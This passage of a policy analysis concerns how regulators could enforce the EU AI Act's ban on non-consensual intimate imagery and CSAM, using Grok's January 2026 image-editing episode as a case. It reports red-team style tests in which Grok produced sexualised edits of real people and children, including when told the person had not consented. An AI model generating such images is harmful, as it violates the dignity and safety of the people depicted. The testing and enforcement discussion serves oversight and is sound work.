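| A filter gets a looser threshold | The provider runs the same test, and the laboratory repeats part of it before release |
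| The service gets a new image model | The laboratory repeats the full test before release |
| Customers get a new function, such as animating a photograph | The laboratory tests that function before release |
| An existing function appears somewhere new, such as beside other people's photographs | The laboratory tests it there before release |
| Somebody publishes a general bypass | The provider closes it within 72 hours, and the laboratory checks the repair |

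The provider should compare each update with version 4.2, which the laboratory tested, rather than with the previous update. Fifty updates that each increased wrongful refusals by 2% would raise them to 2.7 times their original level, although no single update would look alarming.

Regulators adapting the FDA's approach should have a provider closing a public bypass release the repair first and run the fixed test within the next few days. Medical device manufacturers can usually finish testing before release because their users rarely study each update for weaknesses. The repair may temporarily block too many legitimate requests, but that does less harm than leaving the bypass open.

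### Spot tests

A service can also get worse without any announced change, and attackers can improve while the service stays the same. The laboratory can look for both problems by sending requests from ordinary accounts without warning the provider.

Suppose a regulator makes 1,000 casual attempts each month to generate non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and orders a full retest if at least four succeed. For a service with a bypass rate exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of the monthly checks would trigger a retest. That share would rise to about 74% at a bypass rate of 1 in 200 and about 99% at 1 in 100.

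The test requests need to include recently published methods of bypassing safeguards. A laboratory that kept reusing an old list would mostly learn whether the provider still blocked the old methods.

### Which incidents to report

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. A manufacturer that does not yet know the cause can send an incomplete report first. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents.

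The AI Act has a similar reporting duty, but only for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council kept that restriction in the Omnibus, although they gave the AI Office the job of receiving reports about the high-risk systems it supervises. An ordinary image editor is not high-risk, so the example service's provider could discover that its service had made CSAM and have no duty under the Act to tell the AI Office.

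A certification scheme could fill this gap by requiring a report within two days of any confirmed CSAM output or general bypass. Individual reports would work badly for NCII because a service at its limit makes about nine such pictures a day. The provider could instead report monthly NCII totals and explain any sharp increase. If it normally confirms 30 complaints a month, the probability of 45 or more by chance alone is less than 1%.

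An increase in complaints can also mean that the provider has made its complaint form easier to find. A provider may receive few complaints because its safeguards are good, because nobody can find the form, or because many victims never learn that a picture exists. The regulator should compare the complaints with its spot-test results before deciding which explanation is most likely.

### How fast a provider corrects misuse

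The duty to "correct observed or reported misuse" is easier to measure than the duty to prevent it. The time to detect runs from the first public post or complaint about a method of misuse until the provider recognises the problem. The time to fix runs from then until the method stops working.

The regulator needs both the time a provider takes to notice a gap in its safeguards and the time it takes to fix it. Suppose somebody posts a way around a safeguard that leads to 500 additional pictures a day. A provider that notices after 20 days and closes the gap in one day allows 10,500 pictures. A provider that notices after one day and takes three more to close the gap allows 2,000. If the regulator published only the time to fix, the first provider would look three times as fast.

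Repair time should run from the date of a public post or complaint, which outsiders can easily verify, rather than from a date the provider chooses. Otherwise, a company that never reads its complaints would detect nothing and have no repair times to report. The provider's logs can later show whether users had found the method earlier.

The laboratory also has to check that the provider has fixed the cause. A provider can block one phrase in minutes, but users may be able to get around the block with a synonym. The laboratory can have its unskilled testers try the method again, along with several close variations. It can also test the complaint system by submitting twenty reports about its own test pictures, some from people without accounts, and timing the responses.

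If the provider misses a deadline, the regulator should suspend the certificate for the affected function only, so that a failure in the photo editor does not stop customers from generating landscapes. The suspension should end when the laboratory has confirmed the repair. Even if nothing goes wrong, the certificate should expire after a year, because attack methods will have changed.

### Deciding a case without a standard

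None of this was in place when the ban took effect, so an authority that suspects a provider of breaking the ban has to build its case from the text of the Act.

#### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can start with a voluntary request for information or issue a binding decision. It can also enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, though in some countries it needs a judge's permission first. The Omnibus also gives it the powers in the EU's general product rules, which let investigators obtain products under a cover identity. They could therefore test an image editor from ordinary accounts without the provider knowing.

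The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists national authorities' powers, including access to documentation, data sets and source code. But the Act's specific provisions on data sets and source code refer to high-risk systems, so a provider of an image editor might challenge a demand for its training data. A request for the records of its filters seems less open to challenge, because the AI Office can order any company it supervises to give access to its systems and explain them.

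If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, that is about €274,000 a day. The Office can also recover the full cost of its work from a company that has broken the rules. Recovering these costs could matter a great deal because the EU's AI evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

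Before the Office reaches a decision, the company can offer commitments, which the Office can make binding. These could include monthly spot tests, repair deadlines and incident reports, so the Office could impose much of the monitoring described above on one company without waiting for a standard. The Office can reopen the case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if it gave the Office misleading information.

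The Commission was still working on some procedural rules in the autumn of 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. Companies would see the case file only through outside advisers. The Future of Life Institute broadly supports the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), but asks for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information. In NCII cases, these people may include victims and employees, who have good reason to fear exposure.

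#### Which evidence would be enough

Each part of the safeguard condition needs its own evidence.

| Part of the condition | Evidence against the provider | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable outcome | Earlier misuse of the same tool or a similar one, or warnings from staff | Nobody had seen this method before |
| Reproducible outcome | The same request works on new photographs and from new accounts | The picture was an isolated accident |
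| No significant modification | Testers used only the public service | Testers altered the software |
| Reasonable and adequate safeguards | Competitors block the same requests at an affordable cost | The measure would block too many lawful edits |
| Reliable prevention | Repeated successes in tests or in the provider's own records | A larger or better test gives a much lower rate |
| Correction of misuse | Complaints that led to no repair | Records show a prompt and lasting repair |

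Without an official pass mark, the authority will find it much easier to win a case against a very poor service than a borderline one. If 5 of 100 casual attempts succeed, the true rate is probably at least 1.6%, and few people would call that reliable for a service with millions of users. If 12 of 10,000 succeed, the rate is slightly above the example service's limit, but that limit is not legally binding. The authority should therefore begin with clear failures and use its published decisions to show other providers what it expects.

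#### Who has to prove it

The authority probably has to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, but a provider that stays silent takes a considerable risk. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a case about a cement cartel, the Court of Justice held that one side's evidence can require the other to provide an explanation, and that without one, the court may conclude that the first side has proved its case. If the AI Office made twenty fake nudes of volunteers in an afternoon with the provider's system, the provider would have to explain why the test was unrepresentative, and it would need its own test results to do so convincingly.

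In *Orkem* (1989), another competition case, the Court held that the Commission may demand documents and factual answers but may not force a company to admit an infringement. If the same principle applies here, the AI Office can require a company to say how many requests a filter blocked on 3 January, but not whether its safeguards were inadequate.

Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence quoted in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026), argues that whoever makes or shares a picture should have to prove consent, because victims should not have to prove that they refused. In a case against a provider, the authority can avoid much of the dispute over consent by showing that the service never checked for it. That matters more to the adequacy of the safeguards than whether one person agreed.

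### The Grok episode

The events that led to the ban began in late December 2025, when xAI gave users of X a new way to edit pictures with Grok. They could alter a photograph that somebody else had posted, either with a button on the image or by tagging Grok in a reply that described the change. Grok answered the tagged requests in public. Within days, large numbers of users were asking it to put women into bikinis or transparent underwear, and some made the same requests for pictures of children.

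xAI had reason to expect this. In August 2025, a reporter for The Verge tried the company's video generator with a setting called "spicy" and got topless clips of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity.

#### How many images Grok made

Three estimates covered overlapping periods:

| Who made the estimate | Period | Sexualised images | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | about 6,700 an hour | about 160,000 |
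| The New York Times | 9 days up to 8 January | at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | 11 days from 29 December to 8 January | about 3 million of 4.6 million | about 270,000 |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted on X, classified them with the help of AI and applied the proportions to the total. About 65% of the sample was sexualised. The Center estimated that Grok had posted about 23,000 sexualised images of children in total. That estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so the true number could be about 20% higher or lower because of sampling error alone.

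The total of 3 million depends much more on what the Center counted than on sampling error, which is tiny. The Center counted realistic pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or sexual positions. It did not examine the users' requests or the original photographs, so its total may include invented people and people who were already wearing a bikini. The New York Times counted sexualised images of women, which partly explains its lower figure.

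These figures compare sexualised images with all images and leave out refused requests, so they are not bypass rates. Reuters came closer to measuring one when it watched public requests to Grok for ten minutes on 2 January and counted 102 attempts to put people into bikinis. Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with another seven. Ten minutes is a very short sample, but at least one in five attempts succeeded, which is far too many to explain by luck.

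#### What xAI changed

On 9 January, xAI restricted image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. People could still use the Grok app and website for free. The restriction made some abusers easier to identify, since they had to give payment details, but it did not stop subscribers from making the same pictures.

On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also said it would block such images in countries where they were illegal. The announcement came about three weeks after the launch and 12 days after the Reuters count. At the Center's average rate, each day of delay meant roughly 270,000 more sexualised pictures.

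Removing the existing images also took time. According to the Center, 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still publicly accessible on 15 January.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested the new safeguards by uploading clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asking Grok for sexually provocative or humiliating pictures. They often told Grok that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests.

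These tests were small, and a humiliating pose doesn't necessarily expose intimate parts. But a fall from 82% to 67% is too small to count as a fix. In June, Soares reported that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women, and Mindgard's simple prompt worked on Grok too.

#### The investigations

Authorities reacted quickly, but they had to use laws written for other purposes. The table lists the main formal steps through March 2026.

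| Authority | Legal basis | Step |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Ordered X on 8 January to keep documents about Grok, then opened formal proceedings on 26 January |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Opened an investigation into X on 12 January |
| Attorney General of California | State law | Announced an investigation on 14 January and sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January |
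| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection law | Opened investigations on 3 February |
| Paris prosecutor | French criminal law | Had X's Paris offices searched on 3 February in a wider investigation |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | EU data protection law | Opened an inquiry on 17 February |
| Amsterdam District Court | Dutch civil law | Ordered xAI on 26 March to stop making undressed images of people without their consent |

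Private claims followed too. When xAI sued Minnesota in July, it was also facing a class action over Grok and CSAM, according to Stan (2026) in *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban*.

The Amsterdam case is the most informative about proof. xAI argued that it had already taken measures, but shortly before the hearing Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online sexual abuse, had shown that Grok could still make a nude video of a real person. The court therefore doubted the measures and threatened xAI with a penalty of €100,000 a day. These were summary proceedings, in which a claimant needs less proof than an authority would need for a large fine. Even so, xAI had to explain itself after one well-documented failure of its measures.

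#### Applying the safeguard condition

The AI Act ban was not yet in force in January 2026, so nobody can use it to punish xAI for what happened then. If it had been in force, the AI Office would have handled the case, because xAI built both the model and the system, and because Grok was part of X, one of the largest online platforms.

The Office would first have to identify which outputs were prohibited. Recital 12 excludes partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, so most of the bikini pictures were probably outside the NCII ban, however degrading they were. Many of the pictures of children in swimwear might also fall outside the EU definition of CSAM, which generally requires sexually explicit conduct or a sexual depiction of the child's genitals. The figure of 3 million therefore can't be used as a count of violations. Even if only 1% of those pictures exposed intimate parts, that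 would still be 30,000 pictures.

There was evidence of more explicit material. In January, the Internet Watch Foundation said its analysts had found criminal images of girls aged about 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum, where users claimed to have made them with Grok. The AI Office would need to confirm where such images came from, and xAI's logs would be the best evidence.

Grok was a general chatbot, and xAI did not present the editor as a tool for making NCII. The "spicy" setting would support an argument about intended purpose, but it was part of a different function and did not necessarily involve real people. The Office would do better to rely on the safeguard condition.

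Foreseeability would be easy to establish after the Taylor Swift videos. Users typed ordinary requests into the service without any significant technical modification. To establish reproducibility, the Office would have to show that requests for actual nudity worked repeatedly. The bikini requests show that the editor would partly undress people, but a filter might have stopped most attempts to go further.

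Grok's safeguards look inadequate because three other companies' systems refused requests that it accepted, which suggests that better protection was available. xAI could reply that it wanted to allow adult content and that stricter filters would block lawful pictures. That argument is fair for images of invented adults but weak for edits to photographs of strangers. The company announced a block on such edits within three weeks, so it would struggle to argue that a block was technically impossible or too expensive.

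xAI's record is worst on correction. The example service would have had 24 hours to detect a campaign like this and another 72 to block the method. Grok posted many of the results publicly, so xAI could have found them without searching private logs. xAI's first restriction left the function open to anyone who paid, and the second failed in most of Reuters' tests.

On this evidence, xAI would probably have broken the ban if the Office could document enough pictures with exposed intimate parts or sexual activity. An authority relying only on the bikini pictures might well lose. A certifier could have caught the problem before launch, because the change control plan above requires a new test when an editing option appears beside other people's photographs.

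### The first days of the ban

Mantzarlis and Shultz found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. Most of them undressed the woman in a test photograph, with only a consent box as a safeguard.

This does not yet show that the ban has failed, since authorities can hardly close an offshore website within hours. It also does not prove that each site broke the law, because the woman in the test photograph was AI-generated. No identifiable person was undressed, and an operator could claim that its system treats pictures of real people differently. That claim is implausible, but outsiders can't disprove it without uploading a real person's photograph. Mantzarlis and Shultz therefore suggest letting regulators see in full how the sites process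 uploads, or creating a legal safe harbour for tests with donated pictures.

An authority has less need to prove such a claim wrong. A site that advertises undressing needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, and the authority can order the site to produce its consent records. If the site has only a list of ticked boxes, its safeguards are inadequate regardless of what happened to the test photograph.

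#### Member states without a working authority

The AI Office supervises a service like Grok, but many nudification sites will fall to national authorities because their operators use someone else's model. Those authorities were the least ready. Member states had to designate them by 2 August 2025, but in April 2026 the European Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, and three of those designations still awaited final adoption.

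Counts differ depending on what they include. On 17 June, artificialintelligenceact.eu classified the status of national authorities as clear in nine countries, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. Austria, for example, had an office to advise companies but had not appointed an authority to supervise them.

Even a designated authority may lack legal powers. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that her office could not enforce the AI Act until parliament passed a national law, but could act under data protection law in cases involving personal data. Lithuania's regulator said in June that it was too early to know the exact procedures for December.

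Berdaï named Denmark as one of the few countries that already had the necessary law. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had not yet designated its national supervisor. Both statements could be true if Denmark had passed only part of the legislation it needed. Some countries may have completed these steps by December, but a victim there still had to find out whether anyone could take her complaint.

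The Commission's new complaint tool partly solves this, but it covers only systems under the AI Office. Suppose a site uses Alibaba's open-weight model to generate a fake nude image of a woman in Vienna. To work out where to complain, she would have to know that the site's operator did not develop the model. She would then have to complain to an Austrian authority, which may not exist. She could go to court instead, but only if she could identify the operator and afford the case.

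A working authority can order changes to a website and, if the operator ignores the order and no other effective measure is available, ask internet companies to restrict access. This is slower than closing a local business, and the operator can move to a new web address, but it is still worth doing because the site loses some visitors with each move.

#### The requests to app stores and search engines

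On the first day, the European Commission instead used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. It wanted to know whether these services had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they do to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

A request for information does not accuse a company of wrongdoing or remove any apps by itself. But regulators can reach three large companies with offices in the EU much more easily than dozens of anonymous operators. Mantzarlis and Shultz found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites, so at least one of the requests concerns a real route to these services. They also found that the sites relied on Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that did not receive a request. Search engines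 and app stores can make a nudification site harder to find, but people who already know its address can still reach it directly.

### Minnesota's law and xAI's challenge

Minnesota passed a blunter law that bans nudification technology on websites and apps. ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the United States. xAI challenged the law in federal court days before it was due to take effect on 1 August, according to MPR News' *Elon Musk’s company sues Minnesota over new law to bar manipulated images* (2026).

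*Musk's x.AI sues Minnesota over 'nudification' ban* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Minnesota's maximum penalty is $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The EU, by contrast, punishes the provider for supplying a system with inadequate safeguards. If 1% of the example service's users live in Minnesota and the service just meets its NCII limit, it would make about 33 prohibited pictures a year for them. If each counted as an unlawful use, the penalties could reach $16.4 million a year. Under the EU ban, the same pictures might lead to no fine, because the safeguards could still be adequate.

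If a state penalizes each use, it doesn't have to define "adequate". The provider also has a reason to prevent every additional picture, even after passing a test. But no known safeguard stops everything, so a careful provider might withdraw its photo editor from Minnesota, while an offshore nudification site ignores the law.

xAI argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers these tools. Olds (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok sues Minnesota for right to keep ‘nudifying’ images*, rejects this account of the case. In his view, xAI is presenting itself as a champion of free speech while defending a right to produce and host nudified images without consent. He still described the suit as ongoing in October.

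The outcome may depend on how narrowly Minnesota has written its law. When a US law restricts speech because of its content, the state usually has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a law against sharing real intimate pictures without consent met this test. But that law punishes the person who shares the picture, while the new one applies to the company that supplies the tool, and most of the tool's users may be making lawful pictures.

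xAI could argue that requiring good safeguards would protect victims while restricting less speech than penalising every picture that gets through. The EU has chosen roughly that alternative, and recital 14 relies on it to justify the ban's effect on free expression. Minnesota could reply that a safeguard requirement protects nobody until somebody decides how good the safeguards must be, and that the EU had not done so when its own ban took effect.
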